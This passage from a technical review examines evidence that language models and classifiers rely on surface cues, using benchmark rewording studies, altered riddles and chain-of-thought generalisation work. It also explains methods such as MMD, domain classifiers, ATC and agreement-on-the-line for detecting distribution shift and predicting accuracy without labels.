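It is also debatable whether the models were wrong to rely on the pattern. The sentences were so vague that the pattern was the main clue in a prompt to which relation the researchers wanted. Suppose a test combined a person's name with the pattern for occupations, but the expected answer was the person's birthplace. A model that named the occupation would be following the convention it had learned, but its answer would count as an error. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can tie an answer to a particular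 wording, but the size of the fall is partly due to the design of the data.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they had not trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions in which each task has a fixed set of templates. They couldn't see which combinations of template and input a model had been trained on, so they used its correct answers as a proxy. If a model classified a tweet correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4 but not with 3 and 5, they counted 1, 2 and 4 as in-domain for that tweet and 3 and 5 as cross-domain. They then replaced words in all the templates with synonyms and tested the model again. On a tweet-sentiment task, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 85% in-domain to 48% cross-domain, and GPT-4o's from 69% to 36%.

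This procedure would find a gap in almost any model that is sensitive to wording, whatever the training data contained, because a template that has just worked is likely to work again with a few synonyms, and one that has just failed is likely to fail again. The other results don't clearly point to grammar either. By Shaib and colleagues' own criteria, a model that relies on the grammatical pattern should do well in-domain even with antonyms and nonsense, but OLMo 2 got 46% with antonyms and 15% with nonsense, which looks more like reliance on particular words. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2.

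### Rewordings that keep the meaning

A more direct approach is to change the surface of a question, keep its answer, and count how many more mistakes a model makes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, did this for several widely used benchmarks, including multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science, logic and mathematics. They made four kinds of change:

- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces, and words that are split or run together;
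- padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines around the question;
- additions to the prompt, such as a persona or an emotional phrase;
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o.

A language model judged samples of the altered questions, and three expert annotators checked the changes most likely to damage the meaning. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the crucial information.

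The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The average uses only the most damaging change of each kind for each benchmark, so a typical change lowers accuracy by less.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
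| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions lowered scores by less than one point for every model in the table except GPT-5. It should have been among the most damaging changes if these models had mainly memorised the benchmark questions or tied their answers to particular phrases. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o's paraphrases may be worded in a more standard way than the human-written originals, which would make the questions easier. They don't explain GPT-5's fall of 5.7 points, but they ran the model with very little internal reasoning and expect it to perform better without that restriction.

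Typos and odd spacing hurt every model. They make words harder to recognise and break familiar words into unusual tokens, but they don't reverse a correlation that held in training, whereas moving a camera away from the boulder does. The errors could come from the text being harder to read or from thin coverage of such text in training, and there was no human comparison to help separate the two. The padding results look more like a response to something irrelevant, since a blank line removes no information. They also vary greatly between models.

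Romanou and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly in a given wording and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of Y then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions in average accuracy + average variance within a question across its wordings.

The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. It was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. A high score doesn't mean that many answers are wrong. A model that answers 98 questions out of 100 correctly in every wording, and the other two correctly in half of their wordings, is 99% accurate but has a brittleness score of about 50%. The score is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each test only once and couldn't separate that effect from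 the randomness in a model's output.

The ranking of models is less stable than their accuracy. A single kind of change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This matters more than a loss of two or three points to people choosing between models with similar scores.

Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning made it more accurate overall, but the drop in accuracy caused by the three most damaging word-level changes only shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

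### Riddles without the trick

Brittlebench rewords problems without changing their answers. Fascendini and colleagues instead kept most of the wording of a familiar riddle and changed the answer, so their test is a conflict test, like the HANS sentence pairs.

They collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered a few words in each so that a literal answer became correct. For example, they changed one riddle from what has keys but can't open locks (a piano) to what has keys and can open locks (a locksmith, for example). Nine models, none using an extended reasoning mode, answered each of the 60 questions ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. A hundred people, recruited through Princeton University, answered six questions each.

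On average, the models got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered ones. The figures for individual models are estimates that allow for differences between riddles. The last column gives the share of original riddles that the model completed almost word for word in the memory test.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Completed from memory |
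|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4% | 38.0% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 51.5% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.1% | 53.4% | 3% |

The mistakes were the kind a surface cue would produce. In 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick where there wasn't one. For each increase of one standard deviation in how closely a model could recite a riddle, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the original and fell by 24% on the altered version. Difficulty alone wouldn't reverse the effect this way. Neither would thin coverage in the training data, since the models did worse on altered riddles whose originals they knew well.

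However, familiarity with the original riddles doesn't make these errors inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same share of riddles from memory, but Gemini answered three times as many altered riddles correctly. Gemini looked for a trick in 3.4% of the altered riddles, compared with 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference must come from how the two models were built or trained, but the study can't identify the specific cause.

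The comparison with people is somewhat uneven because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, which removed 8 of 600 trials. Almost all the human results therefore come from people who had no memorised answer to interfere. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also say "the horse is called Sunday" before noticing that the cowboy left on Monday.

Some of the altered questions also hint at a trick. They ask "How is this possible?" about something unsurprising, which suggests that there is more to it, and in ordinary text there usually is. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be a reasonable inference from the training data, but argue that the models still fail to check whether the question needs one. Both points are compatible with the models using a shortcut, since a cue that is useful in training can mislead elsewhere.

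### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a computer can generate new versions of a problem and work out their answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) took some problems from GSM8K, a standard benchmark of grade-school word problems, and turned them into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and fell when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy much further, by up to 65%.

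Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem is more informative than changing its numbers. School problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed, so "use every number" is a good rule for the training data but fails when a problem includes an irrelevant one. A drop in accuracy after changing only the numbers has more possible causes. The model may have memorised the original answers, or the new numbers may be harder to calculate with. The models in *GSM-Symbolic* are now more than two years old, so their scores don't show how often current models make these mistakes.

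### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

Models solve many more problems when they write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, a practice called chain-of-thought. Researchers disagree about whether these steps let a model solve new kinds of problems or only imitate solutions it has seen.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought reasoning imitates patterns in the training data. They trained small language models from scratch on artificial tasks, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. When they changed the task, the length of the problem or the format of the prompt, the reasoning broke down as the tests moved away from the training distribution.

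Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reach a more favourable conclusion about tasks that are new as a whole but consist of familiar steps. For example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German in two steps, without training on any English–German pairs.

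Their main theorem bounds the expected loss on the whole task by the losses on the separate steps:

loss on the task ≤ (B·k / ln 2) × (loss on step 1 + … + loss on step T).

Here T is the number of steps, k is the number of tokens in each step, and B is the largest loss possible on a single token. If the final answer is wrong, some step must have been the first to go wrong. Until then the model was on the correct path, so its input was familiar. To produce a wrong token there, it must have given the right token a probability of at most ½, which means a loss of at least ln 2 on that token, or at least (ln 2)/k on average over the step. A model with a small loss on every step therefore rarely makes a first mistake.

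The bound depends on the steps being familiar. When they aren't, Liang and colleagues have to add a term for each step that measures how much the model's loss can differ between the training inputs and the new ones. The theorem explains how a model can handle new combinations of familiar steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can handle a new kind of step.

To test the theory, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on strings of Greek letters. The problems used five operations, such as reversing the string or moving its first letter to the end. The table shows accuracy on problems that required three to nine operations in a row.

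| Training problems | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, working written out | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps, working written out | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three steps, answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

The models that wrote out their working did far better on long problems. They could also use an operation in multi-step problems after practising it only by itself. When the researchers removed one operation from all the multi-step training problems, accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation.

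Accuracy fell more on longer problems than the number of steps alone would explain. The model got 99.3% of three-step problems right, but only 79.3% of nine-step problems. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it should have got 98% of the nine-step problems right. The individual steps had probably become less familiar too, because longer problems come with longer lists of instructions and one of the operations doubles the length of the string.

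Liang and colleagues say that the models trained only on answers overfitted to spurious correlations, but their experiment doesn't identify any. The models may simply be too small to carry out nine operations without writing down the intermediate steps, in which case surface cues didn't cause their failure.

### Shifts in topic, complexity and answer size

The second experiment by Liang and colleagues used ordinary word problems. They fine-tuned two models on 30,000 worked solutions from MetaMathQA, a large collection of mathematics problems, and tested them on GSM8K. They chose the training problems at random in some runs, and in others chose problems that differed from GSM8K in keywords, number of steps, or size of the answer.

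| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 64.4% |
| Random problems, answer only | 8.2% | 19.4% |
| Random problems, worked solutions | 39.1% | 79.2% |
| Different topics, worked solutions | 37.5% | 78.6% |
| Different complexity, worked solutions | 36.6% | 79.5% |
| Different answer sizes, worked solutions | 38.7% | 79.1% |

None of the shifts lowered accuracy by more than about three points. For Qwen2.5, though, they may not have been real shifts. It solved 64.4% of the test problems before any fine-tuning, so it had already learned most of what it needed, and leaving certain topics out of 30,000 further examples could not remove them from its pretraining. Llama 2 is the better test because it started at 2.5%, but its pretraining also included a great deal of unfiltered text.

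The shifts were probably mild as well. Liang and colleagues place MetaMathQA and GSM8K in the same family of data. They measure topic by comparing a problem's keywords with the 20 most common in GSM8K, so a problem about trains could count as a different topic from one about apples, even if both require the same multiplication.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zhao and colleagues could be certain that a test was new to their models, but they had trained those models only on the artificial task. Liang and colleagues used models trained on a great deal of ordinary text, and mostly tested them on new arrangements of steps the models had practised. Both results could hold if chain-of-thought works on new combinations of familiar steps but fails on new steps.

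In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) represent reasoning as a path through a network, where each point is the last few tokens of text and each link is a possible next token. If a network has ten columns of ten points, with every point linked to all the points in the next column, there are 10 billion paths from the first column to the last but only 900 links. A model that has learned all the links can follow paths it has never seen. In their experiments with artificial networks, models could reproduce over 95% of the paths after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them. This ability doesn't help with a test that requires a link the model hasn't learned, because recombining the links it knows cannot supply the missing one.

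This works only if the next token depends on a short stretch of recent text. Writing down the current state of a problem, such as the equation after each operation, makes earlier text unnecessary. A small model that Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned to solve equations without writing these states was no more accurate than one that gave the answer immediately. Liang and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind when they left the remaining instructions and current string out of the written steps, which lowered accuracy on seven-step problems from about 85% to 68%.

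Nadgir and colleagues also found that models which frequently wrote out the state were more accurate, but were less robust when the researchers inserted a random operation into the reasoning, because they tended to carry errors forward from one state to the next. A model trained to reason step by step may therefore generalise better to longer problems but do worse when its reasoning is disturbed, so a single test of "out-of-distribution reasoning" could support either side of the argument.

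In another experiment, the researchers disguised the network by renaming its tokens according to their position. The rules were the same, and a model that discovered the renaming would have needed no extra examples. The models instead needed about as many examples as if every renamed link were a separate fact. They had learned the links visible in the text and made no use of the simpler structure underneath. Their generalisation was limited because they learned correct steps one at a time, not because they relied on a surface cue.

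### Do people reason differently?

When a model makes a mistake after a small change of wording, researchers often treat the mistake as evidence that the model is only matching patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people's everyday reasoning also depends heavily on pattern matching, so such mistakes don't distinguish models from people.

In one study, 142 people and 46 language models were tested on short scenarios with two possible completions. In one scenario, a pot of soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The answer is "colder", since the soup isn't on the stove. People and models both tended to get this wrong, although they did well when the soup was on the stove. People were slightly more accurate about directions when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a painting (64% versus 58%), though the geometry is the same.

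Overall, people chose the expected completion 71% of the time. A second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same questions again, and some defended them, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the errors. The model that best matched the human pattern, gemma-4-12b, did well and badly on much the same categories as people (a correlation of 0.89). The similarity between people and models remained after the researchers controlled for how common the wording was, using word sequences and surprisal.

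Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' artificial neurons. Some responded mainly to the specific content of a scenario and others to its abstract structure. Disturbing the content neurons did more to reduce the resemblance between the models' answers and people's. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people probably do something similar.

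The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first because the experiment could disturb neurons only in models, and two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. The most accurate models also resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average, while gemma-4-12b scored 61%. If errors like the one about the soup come from matching patterns, some models now make fewer of them than people do.

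If an irrelevant change to a question changes a system's answer, that is a sign that something irrelevant affects the answer. It doesn't prove that the system can't reason at all, because by that standard most people couldn't reason either. Users need to know how much accuracy is lost and in which cases. People lost much less than most models on the altered riddles, but the best models did better than people on the everyday scenarios.

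### Tests designed to be new

If the training data are unknown, researchers can also invent tasks unlike anything in them. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and the ones used for official scores are not public.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a current model was 0.50%, after a later correction. It came from Claude Opus 4.6, which also did very badly on the altered riddles. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the test. This harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the score to compare with the earlier one.

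The rise from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September shows that the early low scores weren't a permanent limit of systems built on language models. The answers to the official games weren't available to copy, so the September result is also hard to explain if these systems can only repeat answers from their training text. The March result alone therefore doesn't prove that language models can't deal with unfamiliar tasks.

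The rise in scores doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra can handle unfamiliar problems in general. Once a test has been announced, developers know what kind of task it contains and can train a model on thousands of similar games without seeing the official ones. The official games would then be new only in their details, and better coverage in the training data would account for much of the improvement. The scores aren't enough to determine whether this happened. The model could equally have become better at exploring and at keeping track of what it had tried, which would help with many other tasks.

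The score also depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same games, on the same day, with a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. At least part of its apparent difficulty with new problems was therefore difficulty keeping track of relevant information over a long game. Similarly, the models that worked on strings of letters did worse when they didn't write down the current string.

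One way to distinguish better coverage from a more general ability is to test the same model, without further training, on several new families of games that its developers could not have anticipated. If its score fell back towards the March level on each new family and recovered only after developers trained on similar games, coverage would be the better explanation. If the score stayed high, the model would have learned something that carries over to new kinds of game.

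## Measuring distribution shift and predicting accuracy without labels

The experiments described so far mostly used labelled data from the new distribution to measure lost accuracy. A team that has just installed a camera may have thousands of new pictures and no labels for them. It can still measure how much the inputs have changed and try to predict the classifier's accuracy from its outputs. Neither method reliably shows whether a surface cue has stopped working.

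### Maximum mean discrepancy

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples come from the same distribution. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, base theirs on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The idea is to find a function f that is high on average for one distribution and low for the other. If X is an input from the old distribution P and Y an input from the new distribution Q, then

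MMD(P, Q) = max over f of (E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)]).

The maximum covers only smooth functions of limited size, because a completely free function could separate any two finite samples. Nobody has to search for the best f. For the right family of functions, the squared MMD depends only on a kernel k, which measures how similar two inputs are:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from P and Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them.

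Suppose we record only whether each picture was taken by day or by night, and k is 1 when two pictures match and 0 otherwise. Half the pictures from the old sites were taken at night, compared with 80% of those from the new site. Two old pictures match with probability 0.5, two new ones with probability 0.68, and an old and a new one with probability 0.5. MMD² is therefore 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18, whereas it would be 0 if there were no shift.

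An MMD estimate from a finite sample is rarely exactly 0, so the team needs a threshold. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes the usual method, a permutation test. The team pools all the pictures, splits them at random into two new sets, computes the MMD again, and repeats this many times. If the original MMD is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the team concludes that there is a shift at the 5% level.

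The kernel determines which shifts the test can detect. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, it is also zero for different distributions that share a mean and a variance. The width σ matters in practice. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes a common rule that sets σ to the median distance between examples.

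The test can be positive even when the shift is small. With enough images, it will detect a slight change in average brightness that makes no difference to any classifier.

### The domain classifier

Another way to measure a shift is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The team labels every old picture 0 and every new picture 1, trains this domain classifier on part of the data, and measures its error ε on the rest. With equal numbers of old and new pictures, *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) gives the "proxy A-distance" as

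d = 2(1 − 2ε).

A domain classifier with an error of 0.10 gives a distance of 1.6. A classifier that guesses at random has an error of 0.50 and gives a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives the maximum distance of 2.

The formula comes from a distance between distributions, 2 · max |P(A) − Q(A)|, where the maximum is over every region A that a classifier of the chosen kind can mark off. If the domain classifier labels 10% of the old pictures and 90% of the new ones as "new", the probability of its region differs by 0.8 between the two distributions, so the measured distance is 1.6. A better classifier might find a region with a larger difference, so the measured distance is a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

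### From distance to a bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that a distance of this kind limits how much worse a two-class classifier can do on new data. Let H be the set of rules that the classifier could have learned, such as all linear rules. Leaving out a term for sampling error, every rule h in H satisfies

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

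Here d is a stricter version of the A-distance. Half of d is the largest change, from old data to new, in how often any two rules in H disagree. The last term, λ, is the combined error on old and new data of h*, the rule in H with the lowest combined error. If λ is large, no rule in H works well on both the old and new data, so the old data can't lead to a rule that works well on the new data.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. On the new data, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. Their disagreement rate on the new data exceeds their rate on the old data by at most ½ d. On the old data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates.

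The bound is often too loose to use. Suppose an animal classifier has an error of 5% on old data and a linear domain classifier gives a distance of 1.6. According to Ben-David and colleagues, who worked with linear rules, this distance is a lower bound on the d in the theorem. The theorem's upper bound on the error on new data is then at least 0.05 + 0.8 + λ, or more than 85%, when flipping a coin would give 50%. The bound is this loose because the theorem must hold for the worst pair of rules in H, including pairs that no training procedure would produce. Estimating λ also requires labels from the new distribution, and with enough of those the team could measure the error directly.

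The sampling term that the formula above leaves out can be even worse. Ben-David and colleagues applied the theory to product reviews, using 1,600 word features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews, the term is nearly 10, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than 400 million reviews. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is far too small to give meaningful numbers.

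The distance was still useful for ranking, because it correlated well with the loss from training a classifier on reviews of one kind of product and testing it on another. A team choosing among several old data sets could therefore use a domain classifier to pick one, if it has reason to think λ is small for all of them.

### Distance is not harm

A domain classifier responds to any difference between old and new inputs, whether or not the model in use depends on it. If the new camera prints a logo in the corner of every picture, the domain classifier will tell old pictures from new ones perfectly and the distance will be 2, but an animal classifier that ignores the corner will be as accurate as before.

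The simplified Coloured MNIST is close to the opposite case, as the accuracy of a rule that follows colour falls from 90% to 10%. If both labels are equally common, half the images are red and half are green in both the training and the new data. The only change in the inputs is that colour and shape indicate the same label in 70% of the training images and 30% of the new ones. A domain classifier that detects this has an error of 30%, which gives a distance of 0.8. One that can't recognise the shapes detects no shift. The harmless logo therefore gives a distance at least two and a half times as large as this change does.

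The distance between old and new inputs can be zero even when the model makes errors, because no measure of the inputs alone can detect a change in labelling, such as the one that separated hares from rabbits. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) raises a related objection to methods that train a network until a domain classifier can't tell its internal features for old inputs from those for new ones. The features may match overall but not within each class.

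An early experiment in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, shows how poorly the distance between distributions can predict error. They adapted a program that labels each word's part of speech from financial news to biomedical abstracts. They compared three representations of a word and its context: the original features, 200 random combinations of them, and 200 combinations from a method that looks for features playing the same role in both kinds of text.

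| Representation | Loss on financial news | Distance | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Matched combinations | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original features, the two domains were almost as far apart as possible, but the program still got three quarters of the words right. Random combinations of the features removed most of that distance but more than doubled the error, because they also destroyed information the program needed, as its high loss on financial news shows. The matched combinations brought the domains about as close together as the random ones did, and gave the lowest error.

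### Predicting accuracy from confidence

A distance between distributions does not depend on the model, so a natural alternative is to use the model's outputs. But Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with these outputs, no method can predict accuracy from unlabelled data without assumptions about the classifier or the shift, because the same inputs are compatible with different labels.

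Suppose a classifier labels a picture "bobcat" whenever it detects a short tail. It detects a short tail in 90% of bobcat pictures and 30% of coyote pictures. The two animals are equally common at the old sites, so its error there is 20%. At the new site, it detects a short tail in 84% of pictures.

- If this is label shift, 90% of the animals there must be bobcats, and the error falls to 12%.
- If it is covariate shift, a picture with a short tail is still a coyote a quarter of the time, and the error rises to 23%.

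Nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two cases. If the team knew which one it faced, it could calculate the error as above.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), proposed by Garg and colleagues, instead assumes that a relation between confidence and accuracy carries over to the new data. Confidence here can be the probability that the model gives to its own answer. They set a threshold so that the share of validation examples (held-out, labelled examples from the old distribution) below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. If validation accuracy is 90%, the threshold is the 10th percentile of validation confidence. If 25% of the new inputs then fall below that threshold, the predicted accuracy is 75%. The prediction can be right even if the inputs below the threshold aren't the ones the model gets wrong, as long as the two groups are the same size.

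The table gives the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, for image classifiers. For comparison, it includes two simpler predictions: the model's average confidence, and how often two separately trained copies of the model agree. "New subgroups" are kinds of object missing from training, although their broader class was present. For example, a model trained to recognize dogs from some breeds is tested on others.

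| Test data | Average confidence | Agreement of two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar subgroups | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

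ATC performs well on most of these shifts, but its errors grow where coverage is missing. An 18-point error is too large for most decisions about whether to keep using a model.

### When a surface cue breaks

Garg and colleagues also show that ATC can be exactly right when only a cue's correlation with the label changes. The earlier linear classifier for bobcats and coyotes, which computes 0.4 × tail score + 0.8 × boulder cue, illustrates why. Suppose the strength of the tail score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 5, and the classifier's confidence is the size of its output.

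When the boulder agrees with the label, the output always has the right sign and a size of at least 1. In the exceptions, where it disagrees, the output ranges evenly from −0.6 (wrong) to 1.2 (right), so the classifier gets a third of them wrong. If exceptions make up 6% of the validation pictures, the error is 2%. The threshold is then 0.3, because a third of the exceptions and no other pictures have an output smaller than that in size. If exceptions make up 60% of the pictures at the new site, the error rises to 20%, and 20% of the outputs have a size below the threshold.

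The prediction works here because conflict between tail and boulder lowers the classifier's confidence, and the conflicts look the same at both sites. If tails are also fainter at the new site, with strengths between 0.5 and 2, the classifier gets every exception wrong, but its confidence falls below the threshold for only half of them. ATC then predicts 70% accuracy when the actual accuracy is 40%. Garg and colleagues describe the same failure in their own version of the model.

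Accuracy predictions can be much further off when the core feature doesn't determine the label. In the simplified Coloured MNIST, a model whose probabilities are exactly right for the training distribution follows colour, with 96% confidence when shape agrees and 75% when it doesn't. On the new images, its average confidence is still 81%, and ATC would predict about 77% accuracy if ties were split at random, but its true accuracy is 10%. The model correctly learned that colour is usually right when it conflicts with shape, and detecting that this is no longer true requires labelled images.

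### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. They plotted each pair's agreement on new data against its agreement on old data, on the probit scale used for accuracy on the line. When the networks' accuracies lay close to a line, their agreements did too, and the two lines nearly coincided. For a remade CIFAR-10 test set, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.842 and an offset of −0.216, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an offset of −0.205.

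This gives a way to predict accuracy on new data:

1. Collect several networks for the same task and measure each one's accuracy on labelled old data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair on the old data and on the unlabelled new data.
3. Fit a line to the transformed agreements.
4. Apply that line to each network's transformed old accuracy.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often the network being evaluated agrees with each of the others. The method doesn't require training many networks. Saved copies from different stages of a single training run also gave fairly good estimates, with an average error of 2.2 points on the remade CIFAR-10 set and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

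These are the average errors of ALine-D and ATC, in percentage points, in the tests by Baek and colleagues:

| Test data | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, remade test set | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Camera traps, new sites | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Neither method does well on the last two data sets, where accuracies don't lie close to a line. (On the camera traps, average confidence did slightly better than both, with an error of 4.5 points.) Unlike ATC, though, the agreement method gives a warning, because the agreements in these two data sets were also scattered, and a team can see that without labels. The warning seems reliable only for neural networks. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the agreement line didn't match the accuracy line.

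A shortcut that all the networks share could make the method fail without triggering the warning. If every network classifies the coloured digits by colour, they agree on every image, old or new, and the agreement line predicts no fall in accuracy. The hundred BERT runs agreed almost this closely on sentences with passive premises. None scored above 4% on a two-way choice, so any two runs must have agreed at least 92% of the time. Baek and colleagues leave aside the data sets on which other researchers had found negative correlations between accuracy on old and new data, where shared shortcuts would matter most.

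### Out-of-distribution detection

An estimate of average accuracy doesn't identify the problem inputs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to find them by scoring each input and rejecting those that score too low. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. They report the false positive rate, the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Because OOD inputs in this research usually belong to a new class, the right response is to refuse to classify them.

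In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested whether surface cues interfere with this. They trained networks on Waterbirds, in which waterbirds appear mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land, and varied how often each bird appeared on its usual background. The OOD inputs were either empty scenes of water and land, which contain the cue but no bird, or unrelated images such as house numbers. The table shows the share of these inputs that the detector wrongly accepted. The last column is an average over three sets of unrelated images.

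| Birds on their usual background in training | Empty water and land scenes | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

Detection got worse as the correlation strengthened, but the evidence for this is clearer with the unrelated images than with the empty scenes. The figures for the empty scenes varied by about 12 points between training runs, with only four runs per setting, and hardly changed as the correlation rose from 70% to 90%. The detector also accepted 60% of the empty scenes when the background carried no information about the bird. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the resemblance between these scenes and the training pictures, regardless of the correlation.

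The networks' answers are better evidence that they used the cue. They classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. Similarly, a network trained to recognise grey hair from pictures in which most grey-haired people were men classified 86.5% of bald men as having grey hair.

This detector computed its score from the network's final outputs. Ming and colleagues also tried detectors that use the network's internal features, including one that measures how far an input is from the typical features of each class. With 70% of birds on their usual background, a detector based on plain confidence accepted 47.5% of unrelated images, while the distance-based detector accepted 0.8%. The improvement was smaller for the empty scenes, where the share accepted fell from 74.7% to 69.4%.

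Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector of this kind would miss the main failure that surface cues cause. A waterbird on land belongs to a known class and stands on a familiar background, so it doesn't count as out-of-distribution for these detectors, and the classifier may confidently label it a landbird.

### Confident hallucinations

Language models have a similar problem with questions whose answers they haven't learned. Many methods for detecting hallucinations (plausible but false statements) look for signs of uncertainty. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people, each with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random.

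When ρ was 0, some detectors worked well on questions about people the models had never read about. At ρ = 0.9, most of the detectors performed poorly, including one that examined the models' internal activity. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about these people also worked less well as ρ rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

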